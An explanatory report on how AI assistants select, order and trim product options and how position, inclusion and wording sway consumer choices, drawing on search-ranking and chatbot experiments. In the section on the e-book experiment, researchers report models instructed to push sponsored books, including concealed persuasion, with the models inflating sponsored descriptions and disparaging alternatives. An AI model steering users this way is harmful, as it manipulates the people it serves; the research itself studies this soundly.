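# How the order and number of options in AI recommendations affect what people choose

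## How AI assistants select, order and cut down options

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text. People ask these assistants what to buy, where to stay and which source to trust. Their answers usually list a few of the many options, with one placed first.

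The *choice architecture* of a decision is the order, number, defaults and wording of the options presented to a person. Shops, menus and search engines all have one. An AI assistant's is unusual because the same model both picks the products and decides how to describe them, as *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out. A search engine mostly ranks descriptions that other people wrote.

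### From the question to the answer

Suppose a runner asks ChatGPT, "Which running watch should I buy?" Four decisions determine what she sees: which watches the search returns, the order in which the model receives them, the order in which the answer lists them, and how many the answer includes.

ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers, according to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. It may send narrower queries after seeing the first results. It can also use saved facts about the user in these queries. In OpenAI's example, when a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". In the same way, if a runner who once mentioned a tight budget asks for a watch, ChatGPT could search for cheap watches even though the runner didn't ask for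 a cheap one.

Google's AI search works similarly. In its guide for website owners, Google describes a "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related queries at the same time. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Those two queries lead to quite different products, so the choice of queries already favours some options over others. The system then fetches pages and the model writes its answer from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

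For shopping questions, ChatGPT uses product data from retailers as well as web pages. Retailers including Target and Best Buy send this data directly, and products from merchants on Shopify, a platform for online shops, are already included, according to OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026). A watch sold only by a small shop outside these channels can appear in an answer only if ChatGPT finds it on an ordinary web page.

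What the model learned in training can also affect which options it selects. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* lists responses that the model generates before it considers new search results among the factors that help determine which products appear. A well-known brand may therefore be a candidate before the search begins. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), an audit of brand mentions in AI search, found brand names in the models' search queries. Between 34% and 39% of the brands that OpenAI's GPT mentioned appeared only in searches after the first, when the model could already react to what it had found. Some brands in the answers matched no retrieved source. This does not prove that the model supplied them from memory, because the researchers could see only the sources that each platform returned.

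AI assistants more often name brands that turn up in their searches. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) tracked brands across 34,960 answers to questions that mentioned no brand. GPT named the brand in 2.8% of answers when it had neither cited the brand's own website nor included the brand's name in a search query. The rate was 49.0% when it had only cited the website and 91.4% when it had done both, though only 128 answers fell into that last group. These figures don't isolate the effect of retrieval, because a brand that suits the question well tends to appear in both the search and the answer.

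The model then receives the search results as text. The order of the options in that text is the *input order*. The runner never sees it, but it may affect what she reads, because language models can favour an option based on its position in the text they receive. This tendency is called *model order bias*. The *output order* is the order of the options in the finished answer, and it may differ from the input order.

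OpenAI says ChatGPT selects products based on their price, reviews and descriptions, the user's question, and what the user has said before. It gives price more weight if the user names a budget. OpenAI acknowledges that this process can leave out products the user might want. For example, someone who once said they dislike clowns may see no clown costumes for their dog, even though they might have been open to one. OpenAI also lists the factors that rank the merchants selling a given product (availability, price, quality, and whether the merchant is the maker or main seller), but it gives no separate rule for which product comes first. The order of merchants matters because the initial answer typically shows the first merchant's price, which may not be the lowest.

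The assistant's last decision is how many options to name. If its searches turn up thirty watches and its answer names four, the runner isn't told that the other twenty-six were candidates. OpenAI does warn that not every available product will appear. The options a person weighs before choosing are called her *consideration set*. Unless the runner asks for more or looks elsewhere, hers can contain only those four and any watches she already had in mind.

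### The layouts in use

The same four watches can reach the runner in several forms, which differ mainly in how much work it takes to see anything else.

| Layout | What the user sees | Where the other options are |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked list | Links or products in order, each open to inspection | Further down, or on the next page |
| Product carousel | A row of cards with pictures and prices | Off the edge of the screen, until the user swipes |
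| Prose naming several brands | A few products with a comment on each | Behind a follow-up question |
| AI summary above search results | One text, with the usual links below it | In the links |
| One recommendation | A single product with reasons for it | Behind a follow-up question |

A *ranked list* in the strict sense shows several options that the user can open and compare, as on a classic search page. ChatGPT often shows products in a carousel, and since March 2026 also in a grid or in a table that compares their prices, reviews and features side by side. Some products carry labels such as "Budget-friendly" or "Most popular". ChatGPT generates these labels, and OpenAI says they are not verified statements. "Budget-friendly" may mean only that reviewers often mention good value.

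An *AI summary* is a machine-written text that condenses several sources. These may be customer reviews, as in ChatGPT's review digests, or web pages, as in Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the search results. How many sources a reader sees depends partly on the device. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) note in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that in April 2025 a desktop browser highlighted at most three sources beside an Overview, while a phone might show none until the user tapped "Show more".

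An Overview also draws on websites outside the links beneath it. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 Google searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. They found that 29.8% of the websites the Overviews cited did not appear in the first page of results for the same search (WashU, 2026). The runner who scrolls down from the summary to the links therefore sees a second selection, which Google made by a different process.

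*Single-answer presentation* covers the last two rows of the table, where the user gets one recommendation or one synthesised text, either instead of a list or above it. A summary that names five watches still counts as a single answer, because the user receives one finished account rather than a set of sources to compare for herself.

### From ranked links to one answer

Google launched in 1998, and for years it selected and ranked sources, leaving users to decide what to read and whom to trust. From the early 2000s, it added maps, local results and product search to the ten plain links. A larger change came with featured snippets, passages that Google copies from a web page and places above the links. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Surges Across 9 Industries* dates these to 2014. Amazon introduced its voice assistant, Alexa, in the same year. A speaker without a screen cannot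 usefully read out ten links, so a spoken reply tends to give one answer.

Google launched AI summaries in May 2023 and made them broadly available in the United States a year later, according to Digiday's *Google's AI Overviews reach over 2 billion monthly users*. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT on 31 October 2024, and the feature could pass queries to outside providers such as Microsoft's Bing (SiliconANGLE, 2024). ChatGPT began showing product recommendations with picture cards on 28 April 2025, according to PPC Land's *How ChatGPT product results are selected, displayed and ranked* (2025). In May 2025, Google opened AI Mode, a conversational form of search, to users in the United States.

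In March 2026 OpenAI stepped back from its first attempt at letting people pay inside ChatGPT and said it would focus on helping them find products. Merchants went back to their own checkouts, so ChatGPT influences a purchase mostly while the shopper is still deciding what to buy.

Google has been merging its list of search results with its AI answers. In July, Pichai told investors that the company had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). On the next quarter's call he included traditional search too, describing "one seamless experience" across all three, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*. Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, write that shoppers used to find reviews through search engines, endorsements from influencers and rankings on marketplaces, and could decide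 how far to trust each. They say a chatbot merges these into a single account of what to buy.

Companies report very large user numbers for their AI products. Google claims more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than a billion for AI Mode, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. The Gemini app has also reached a billion users, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. A monthly user may have used a product only once, so the share of searches is a more cautious measure. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb reported by Goodwin (2026) in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*.

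Published estimates of how often an Overview appears vary widely. Chapekis and colleagues used the browsing records of 900 American adults and found an Overview on about 18% of searches made in March 2025. The figure was 13.7% in the Washington University audit a year later. By October 2026, commercial trackers were reporting a figure above 80%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews*.

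Some of that gap is probably real growth between spring and autumn, but much of it must come from the choice of searches. The audit used trending topics, and one of the trackers, SE Ranking, counted only searches for brands. Another tracker, seoClarity, had recently found a figure nearer 62%. Only the browsing records show what a broad sample of people typed, and they are the oldest of these sources.

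For the running watch, the wording of the request is a better guide to whether an Overview appears than any average. In the audit, nearly 65% of searches phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of other searches. Search Engine Journal's *Google Shares First AI Mode Usage Data After One Year* reports, from Google's own data, a 40% rise in AI Mode decision questions that begin with "which". The same data show shoppers starting in traditional search and moving to AI Mode for more specific questions, so many of them see both a list of results and an AI answer during one purchase.

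### Order, inclusion and wording

Suppose a runner buys the watch that an AI assistant named first. She may have chosen it because it came first, because the answer brought it to her attention and she would have bought it wherever it appeared, or because the description persuaded her. People often confuse these explanations, but each needs its own test.

A *position effect* is a change in how often people choose an option, caused by moving it within a list or answer without changing its content. A *primacy effect* is a position effect that favours the options that come first. To measure a position effect, a researcher has to show different people the same watches with the same descriptions in different orders. Measuring the effect of inclusion requires comparing answers that name a watch with answers that leave it out, and measuring the effect of wording requires changing the watch's description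 while keeping it in the same place.

Salvi and his colleagues separated the effects of order and wording in an experiment where people chose an e-book with the help of a chatbot. In one condition, the chatbot put randomly chosen "sponsored" books first in a carousel and kept their original, neutral descriptions. In another, the carousel looked the same, but the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Persuasion changed people's choices much more than placement did. If the researchers had run only the second condition, they could easily have attributed the whole effect to "AI recommendations".

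In *From Prompt to Purchase*, Iannelli and Ai (2026), who work at the company Scrunch AI, studied the effect of including a brand in an assistant's answer. They linked people's chatbot conversations to their browsing records to see whether users went on to search for a brand that the assistant had named. Many mentions concern things the user already has ("your Netflix download"), and the later visits come from existing habits rather than the mention, so they separated recommendations from passing mentions. They also compared the named brand with others in its category that the answer had left out. Their design can't show much about the effect of order, because it treats a brand the same whether it is named first, third or last.

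Zac and Gal similarly distinguish between which products a chatbot shows and how it describes them. In their shopping experiment, the chatbot suggested "something that feels a little more premium" to a participant looking for a black T-shirt. Wording like this can influence a shopper wherever it appears in the answer.

A *sponsored placement* is a position or mention that someone has paid for. Payment can affect whether an option is included and where it appears, and in a chatbot it could in principle affect the wording too. *Steering* is a broader term for arranging or wording options so that people choose what someone other than the user wants them to choose. A company that favours its own products is steering even if no advertiser has paid it.

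In everyday answers, which products an assistant includes, how it orders them and how it describes them can all influence choice at once. An assistant that lists its best match first will often describe that product most warmly too, so sales records showing that people buy the first product cannot separate the effect of order from the effect of description. Cutting a list from five watches to one removes four options and leaves the fifth with nothing to be ranked above, so any influence a lone recommendation has must come from its inclusion and its description.

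## Why position can change a choice: theory and earlier experiments on ranked lists

Researchers studied position effects in lists of web links and hotels for years before AI assistants began recommending products. Their work offers several explanations of why people choose what comes first, and a baseline for the newer experiments.

### Two models of how people read a list

Suppose a travel site shows someone three hotels, and she has a 0.3 chance of clicking on each one once she has looked at it. This chance is the hotel's *appeal*.

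In the *position-based model*, the chance that a user clicks on a hotel is the chance that she looks at its position multiplied by the hotel's appeal, which is the chance that she clicks on it once she has looked. If three hotels each have an appeal of 30%, and she always looks at the first position, looks at the second 60% of the time and looks at the third 40% of the time, their chances of a click are 30%, 18% and 12%. The top hotel gets two and a half times as many clicks as the equally appealing hotel at the bottom.

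In the *cascade model*, a person choosing a hotel reads the list from the top and stops at the first one she finds acceptable. If each hotel has a 30% chance of being acceptable, she chooses the first with probability 0.3. She chooses the second only if she rejects the first, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. She chooses the third only if she rejects the first two, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147.

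| Position | Position-based: chance she looks | Position-based: chance of a click | Cascade: chance she looks | Cascade: chance of a click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.21 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 0.147 |

The models predict different effects when the top hotel improves. If its appeal rises to 0.6, the second hotel's chance falls from 0.21 to 0.12 in the cascade model, because more people stop before they reach it. In the position-based model, the second hotel's chance stays at 0.18, because the chance of looking at a position doesn't depend on the hotels above it.

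If an assistant names only one of the three hotels, that hotel has a 0.30 chance of being clicked in both models, the same as it had at the top of the list, and the other two have no chance. Its share of all clicks rises to 100%, from 50% in the position-based model and about 46% in the cascade model, but only because the other two can no longer be clicked. In the cascade model, the chance that she clicks on anything falls from 0.657 to 0.30.

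That last prediction looks wrong for someone who needs a room tonight. She may well accept the only hotel offered, even if she would have passed over it in a list. Neither model allows for this, because in both, a hotel's appeal does not depend on the other options.

### Search costs and signals of quality

The position-based model assumes that people look less at lower positions. One possible reason is that looking takes effort. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) uses Weitzman's 1979 model of search, in which a person keeps looking as long as the expected gain from the next option is worth more than the effort of inspecting it. Suppose the next hotel has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $20 more to our traveller than the best she has found, and is otherwise no better. The expected gain is $2, so she stops if scrolling down to the hotel and reading about it takes more than $2 worth of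 effort. Hotels further down take more effort to reach, so she inspects fewer of them, even if she infers nothing from the order.

A traveler may also read a high position as a sign of quality. In that case, she clicks on the top hotel because she expects it to be better, and would do so even if inspecting the others took no effort.

These explanations imply different remedies. Putting every hotel on one screen would reduce the effort of searching, but it wouldn't stop her from treating first place as a recommendation. Telling her that the order was random might stop her from doing that.

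Following the order is often reasonable. A traveller who knows nothing about a city does well to rely on a ranking if whoever made it knows more than she does and ranked by what she cares about. The case for relying on it is stronger if a poor choice would matter little to her compared with the time she saves, and weaker if the company doing the ranking earns more from some options than from others.

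Even when a travel site ranks hotels to increase its own revenue, its interest can overlap with the traveller's. Expedia takes a share of the price of each booking, and *Heterogeneous Position Effects and the Power of Rankings* (Greminger, 2022) explains why it might still earn more by putting a cheaper hotel first. Suppose hotel A costs $100 and hotel B costs $150. If moving to the top would win either hotel four extra bookings, B should go first, because it would bring in $600 in bookings rather than $400. But if the move would win A four extra bookings and B only two, A should go first, because it would bring in $400 rather than $300.

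In Expedia's data, cheaper hotels gained more from a high position, as did hotels with other attractive features. The position-based model predicts this. Moving from third place to first raises the chance of being seen by 0.6, which adds 0.18 to the click chance of a hotel with an appeal of 0.3 but only 0.06 if its appeal is 0.1. In studies of search advertising, however, the most clickable ads gained least from a high position. Greminger suggests that people often come to a general search engine with a particular result in mind, whereas hotel shoppers use the list to compare options.

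In Greminger's simulations, consumers gained up to 0.92% from revenue-maximising rankings compared with a random order, close to the 0.98% they gained from the ranking that serves them best. This is reassuring when a site earns the same percentage on every hotel. The result doesn't apply to a site that earns a higher commission on some hotels, because it has a reason to promote them whether or not they suit the traveller.

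### Why click records cannot separate position from quality

People click more on what comes first. Epstein and Robertson (2015), in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, in which the first result drew 32.5% of clicks and the second 17.6%. But search engines are designed to put the best result first, so the first result would probably draw the most clicks even if position had no effect.

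Suppose a hotel site's records show a click rate of 0.30 for the first hotel listed and 0.18 for the second. The two hotels may be equally appealing, with everyone looking at the first but only 60% of people looking at the second. Or everyone may look at both and find the second less appealing. Moving the second hotel to the top would raise its click rate to 0.30 if the hotels are equally appealing, but leave it at 0.18 if everyone already looks at both. Economists call this an identification problem because the data fit both explanations, and collecting more of the same data would not show which is right.

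In the same analysis, the last result on the first page drew 140% more clicks than the first result on the second page. Neighbouring results probably differ little in relevance, so most of that drop must come from the effort of turning the page.

Random ordering separates the effect of position from that of the hotels' appeal. If a site shuffles its hotels for each search, the average appeal at each position will be about the same over thousands of searches, so any remaining difference in clicks must come from position.

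### Reordered Google results

Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google we trust*, 2007) gave American college students ten search tasks and tracked their eye movements as they read pages of Google results. One group saw Google's own order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw all ten reversed. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when those links had less relevant descriptions. Those who saw the worse orderings read more carefully but still did less well. Pan and colleagues concluded that students trusted Google's ranking more than their own judgement, which supports the idea that people read rank as a sign of quality.

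A later replication complicates this finding. In *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in April 2016 with 25 students in Germany. Students again read reversed pages differently, spending an average of 37.6 seconds on each, compared with 16.5 seconds on a normal page. Position influenced what they looked at more than relevance did, but their clicks depended on relevance rather than position.

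Students may have become less trusting in the intervening years, but with only about eight people in each group, the replication could easily have missed a moderate effect on clicks. Many of its tasks also had one right answer. Unlike a traveller comparing hotels, a student looking for the homepage of the Hagenbeck zoo can often tell from a link's description that it leads somewhere else.

### Randomly ordered hotels

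Ursu studied real purchases on a much larger scale, analysing 166,036 hotel searches made on Expedia between November 2012 and June 2013. In about a third of them, Expedia had listed the hotels in random order as an experiment.

In the random lists, hotels in the first five positions were about 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than hotels below position 20. The advantage was 2.7 points for positions 6 to 10 and 0.8 points for positions 16 to 20. Because the order was random, differences in hotel quality can't explain this pattern.

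Hotels higher in the list also got more bookings, but only because more people opened their pages. Among people who opened a hotel's page, its position made no measurable difference to whether they booked it. About 7% of clicks in the random lists led to a booking, and Ursu's estimates are consistent with a difference of at most about half a percentage point between the top five positions and the lowest ones. Position therefore affected which hotels people considered, and people chose among those based on the hotels themselves.

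Under Expedia's normal ranking, by contrast, hotels listed higher drew more clicks and more bookings per click. Better hotels at the top could produce this pattern, so an analyst couldn't conclude from those records alone that a high position persuades people to book.

The error from not randomizing the order can be large. The published version of *The Power of Rankings* (2018) estimates the average effect of one position, expressed as a search cost, at $1.92. Ursu's earlier dissertation estimated it at $2.64 and cites estimates of up to $35 from research without random ordering.

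Ursu also tried to separate search costs from signals of quality. Expedia sometimes placed an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel in position 5, which pushed the fifth-ranked hotel down to position 6. That hotel was then about two percentage points less likely to get a click. Ursu attributes the drop to search costs, because the hotel was still ranked fifth and any signal of quality from its rank was unchanged.

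This evidence is weaker than the rest. The simplest version of the estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the data don't show how many people clicked on the advertisement instead. The test also concerns the middle of a long list, and a traveller who sees no difference in quality between fifth and sixth place might still treat first place as a recommendation.

Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and it over-represented those that ended in a booking. The results therefore exclude everyone who left without clicking on a hotel, including people who may have left because the first hotel was poor.

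### Search rankings and votes

Epstein and Robertson tested whether order can change opinions as well as clicks. Their paper, which Epstein (2023) later included in testimony to the US Senate, describes five experiments with 4,556 people. In the first three, 306 people in San Diego chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election. After reading short biographies and stating a preference, they spent up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, but one group saw the pages favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw a neutral order. Everyone then stated their preference again.

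The researchers summarised the results with a measure they call "vote manipulation power". It is the percentage increase, from before the search to after it, in the number of people in the two biased groups who supported the candidate their ranking favoured. In the first experiment that number rose from 31 to 46, an increase of 48.4%. Across the three San Diego experiments, the increase ranged from 36.7% to 63.3%.

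Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that this measure adds together gains for opposing candidates. In the first experiment, the pro-Gillard order won Gillard 14 votes, while the pro-Abbott order won Abbott one. A search engine trying to swing an election would favour only one candidate, so it could not achieve the combined gain.

The objection matters most for the experiment in India, where 2,150 people took part during the 2014 national election. Biased rankings increased support for the favoured candidates by 10.6% on Epstein and Robertson's measure. Zweig recalculates the gain as a share of everyone in each group and gets between 2% and 4%, depending on the candidate. She also criticises the widely quoted claim that rankings can shift 80% of voters in some groups. The 80% figure comes from one of many subgroups that the researchers examined, and examining many subgroups can produce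 an extreme figure by chance.

Her criticism leaves a large effect standing in the United States, though. In an online experiment with 2,100 Americans, it is possible to set the disputed measure aside and simply compare how each group said it would vote:

| Search order | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring Gillard | 45% | 70% |
| Neutral | 48% | 54% |
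| Favouring Abbott | 45% | 33% |

Two groups that saw the same pages in differently biased orders ended up 37 percentage points apart. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) reports three further experiments that reproduced the effect with 3,600 people in 39 countries.

Prior knowledge probably explains much of the difference between the American and Indian results. On a scale of 1 to 10, the Americans online rated their familiarity with the Australian candidates at 1.9 on average, while the Indian voters rated their familiarity with their own candidates between 7.7 and 8.5. Within the American sample too, people who knew less about the candidates shifted about twice as much on Epstein and Robertson's measure. Someone buying her first running watch also knows little about her options, so their order may affect her choice more than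 it affected the Indian voters'.

The order also changed what people read. The Americans online searched for about five minutes and concentrated on the highest results, so those with the pro-Gillard ranking read mostly pages that favoured her. Even people who placed no special trust in the ranking could have changed their minds, because they stopped reading before they reached the pages that favoured her opponent. How long the change lasts is unknown, because Epstein and Robertson asked for preferences immediately after the search. They acknowledge that the effect may be temporary.

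### Why chat may be different

An AI assistant usually names fewer options than the typical list in Ursu's Expedia data, which had 31 hotels. Much of the position effect in that data came from people not getting far down the list, whereas an answer with three hotels may fit on one screen. Suppose the chances of someone looking at those three hotels were 1.0, 0.95 and 0.9, and the chance of clicking each one after seeing it was 0.3. Their click chances would then be 0.30, 0.285 and 0.27, so order would hardly matter. However, people could still scroll to a hotel at the bottom of Expedia's list, which they can't do for one that an assistant leaves out.

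Prose is also harder to skim than a list of links. Someone reading a paragraph about three hotels reads about them in the order the assistant wrote about them, and the first may become the standard for the others ("cheaper, but further from the station"). Moving a hotel often means rewriting the comparison, which makes it harder for an experimenter to change only the order.

An assistant's reasons could weaken or strengthen the effect of position. They give the user something besides rank to go on, and people in the voting experiments relied less on order when they knew more. But a user who finds the reasons convincing may choose straight from the answer without looking at an option's details. On Expedia, position stopped mattering once travellers had opened a hotel's page and seen its details. An assistant can also say outright that its first option is the best one for the user, while a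 ranked list only implies that its first option is good.

Follow-up questions make it easier to keep searching, since the traveller can ask for somewhere quieter in one sentence. But she has to think of asking, and browsing records and experiments with AI assistants could show how often people do. If she does ask, she gets a new list with a different hotel first, so her final choice may depend on the order of several short lists.

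## Experiments on order and placement in AI recommendations

In the experiment that separated order from wording, Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 American e-book readers in January and February 2026 to pick one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page. The rest used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235B or DeepSeek v3.2.

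The readers didn't know that a fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". No publisher had paid for this, and the software picked the sponsored books at random. It promoted them differently in each of five groups:

- **Search placement:** Each page had ten results, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Chat placement:** The chatbot showed five books in a carousel. The sponsored book came first, and every book kept its catalogue description.
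- **Persuasion:** The carousel was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to talk readers into choosing the sponsored book.
- **Persuasion with labels:** The researchers also warned readers that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored".
- **Concealed persuasion:** The researchers instructed the model to persuade readers without making them suspicious.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Detection score | Kept the book instead of $1 |
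|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% |

The detection score is the average of the readers' individual scores in a group. Each reader's score is the share of the books they named as favoured that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

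### The effect of first place alone

In the chat placement group, 26.8% of readers chose a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues compare this with 20%, the rate they would expect if people chose at random. Readers who always picked their favourite book would also choose a sponsored one 20% of the time on average, because the software selected the sponsored books at random. A rate reliably above 20% therefore means that the promotion changed some people's choices.

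The sponsored book came first in every chat group (the instructions for the persuasion groups describe it as "generally" first), so no group saw the books in a fully random order. But the book in first place was chosen at random from the five, which is enough to measure the effect of coming first, though not to show whether second place is better than fifth.

Readers chose the first book 26.8% of the time and each of the other four 18.3% of the time on average, so the first book was about one and a half times as likely to be chosen as any one of the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 22.5% to 31.2%, so the advantage over chance (20%) could be as small as 2.5 percentage points or as large as about 11. A carousel may hide its last cards until the reader swipes, so some of the advantage may come from people who never saw all five books.

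The 20% baseline also holds only if the models showed all five books, as the researchers instructed them to. If a model left out one of the unsponsored books, the chance rate for that carousel would be 25%.

The models could also write text around the carousel, and they could see which book was sponsored, although they were told to ignore this. Salvi and colleagues found almost no difference between the language used for sponsored books and for the others in this group. Even so, 37.5% of readers chose a sponsored book with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 21.0% with Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3. Since the sponsored book came first with every model, a real difference would have to come from the books the models found or the text they added. However, each model had only about 80 readers, and none of the differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

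The measured effect of placement in search was smaller and may have been zero. The 22.4% rate is not significantly different from 20%, and the 4.4-point gap between chat and search is not significantly different from zero. The data are consistent with chat placement being anywhere from 3.9 points less effective than search placement to 12.7 points more effective. The researchers planned for about 400 people per group, enough to detect a difference of roughly 10 points. They would have needed about 1,500 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.4 points.

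Besides the interface, the two groups also differed in how many books were promoted, with two out of ten in search and one out of five in chat. If only the top position attracts extra choices, the second sponsored book on each search page would make the effect in search look smaller. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that people are slightly more likely to choose a book when it comes first in a chatbot's carousel, but it doesn't show whether coming first matters more in chat than in search.

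### Persuasion, labels and detection

Persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over chat placement. The sponsored book came first in both groups, so this is the effect of persuasive wording on a book already listed first. Persuasion might work just as well for the fifth book, or first place might make the model's praise more convincing. Testing this would require a group in which the model promoted a book lower on the list.

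The models praised the sponsored books and often played down the others. Their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and they added caveats to the other books or gave them a single flat sentence. Readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model played down the others more. This is only a correlation, because the models decided when to use each tactic, and a reader who already liked the sponsored book may have prompted different descriptions. But it suggests how an answer that names five options could work much like a single recommendation, if the reader concludes that only one is worth opening.

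The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 55.5% with labels and a warning, compared with 61.2% without them. This difference was not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a reduction of up to about 15 points. The data also don't show how labels affect the advantage of first place, because no group saw labels on neutrally described books. People might well skip a plainly described book labeled "Sponsored", as many skip advertisements in search results.

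The persuasion was less effective when the models concealed it. The researchers told the models to keep their descriptions similar in length, and sponsored books' descriptions went from 67 words longer than the others to 29 words longer. The models also tailored their descriptions less to the reader's stated tastes. Still, 40.7% of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 26.8% with placement alone.

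Most readers in every group reported no bias. Those who did report it in the persuasion group identified the books the chatbot favoured with an average accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 37.6% for the few who reported it in the chat placement group. This is unsurprising, because a reader who sees one carousel has nothing to compare it with and can't tell whether the first book is there because it fits her request best.

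Only 39.9% of the labelled group reported bias, even though the researchers had warned all of them. This figure is harder to interpret because the survey asked whether participants had noticed "any bias" in the recommendations, and a reader who sees a clearly marked promotion may not think of it as bias. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that readers may have registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice.

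### The choice between the book and a dollar

After choosing a book, each reader could keep it or take a $1 bonus instead. If persuasion had pushed people into choosing books they didn't want, more readers in the persuasion groups should have taken the dollar. But they kept their books at least as often as the others, and no difference between groups was statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models had genuinely convinced readers.

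That conclusion seems too strong. The average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, yet roughly two-thirds of readers preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked. Many of them evidently didn't care much about their choice, and such people are probably easier to influence. A runner spending $300 on a watch has more reason to check what the assistant tells her. The result does show that persuasion didn't make readers less willing to keep their books, at least by this measure.

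The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone reconsider. The share of people keeping their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group, which could be chance, 3.2 points in the chat placement group and about 5 points in each persuasion group. These drops look small partly because most people had already taken the dollar. In the persuasion group without labels or concealment, about 152 of the 404 readers had kept their book, and 26 of them (about one in six) switched to cash.

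### AI summaries before and after customer reviews

The order in which an assistant presents information about a single product can also influence people's choices. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the AI-written summaries that Amazon places above its customer reviews. The study is relevant to cases where an AI summary appears before its sources, although it didn't test a position effect in the strict sense, because participants weren't choosing from a list.

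The 278 participants imagined that a friend had asked them to buy four products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. For each product, they first saw its Amazon title, picture and description. Half the participants, chosen at random, then read the AI summary followed by four customer reviews, while the other half read the reviews first. After each step, they rated on five-point scales how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it.

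The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The researchers made a matching pair of summaries by reversing the judgements in Amazon's own text. For example, a camera's autofocus was described as "fast" in one version and "slow" in the other.

Wang and colleagues measured how far people's ratings moved towards each source just after they read it. A one-point drop after a negative summary counts as +1, as does a one-point rise after a positive summary. Averaged over both sources, attitude ratings moved 0.250 points further, and purchase intent ratings 0.221 points further, when the summary came first.

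This average combines two different results. The reviews had about the same influence in either place. The summary's influence was greater when it came first, by 0.503 points on attitude and 0.442 points on purchase intent. If people had given more weight to whatever they read first, the reviews would have lost influence by coming second, and the average would have been close to zero. The experiment therefore shows that a summary has more influence when it comes before the reviews, but it doesn't show a general advantage for whatever comes first.

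The gain was also much larger for negative summaries. The coefficients that Wang and colleagues report imply the following shifts in attitude towards the summary, for someone with an average rating beforehand:

| AI summary | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Part of this difference may come from the rating scale. Sellers write product descriptions to be appealing, so many people probably began with a favourable rating. Someone who has given a camera four out of five can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three.

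The design also doesn't show how much order affected people's final opinions, because it measures each step separately. Suppose someone lowers her rating by two points after a negative summary, then raises it by two after positive reviews. Both sources count as having strongly influenced her, yet she ends where she started. When the summary and reviews conflicted, people generally moved more towards the reviews, which suggests reading them can undo much of a summary's early influence. But on a real shopping site, a person may read the summary and never open the reviews.

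The participants also ranked the sources by how helpful they had been, and usually put the reviews first. In 27.8% of the judgements about purchase intent, people ranked the reviews above the summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only 4.8%. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate the influence of AI summaries.

Some of these cases may have a more innocent explanation. If a summary calls a leash flimsy and four customers then agree, a reader may lower her rating after the summary and leave it there. She can reasonably say the reviews helped her more, because they gave her reason to believe the summary. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning the researchers hadn't specified it in advance.

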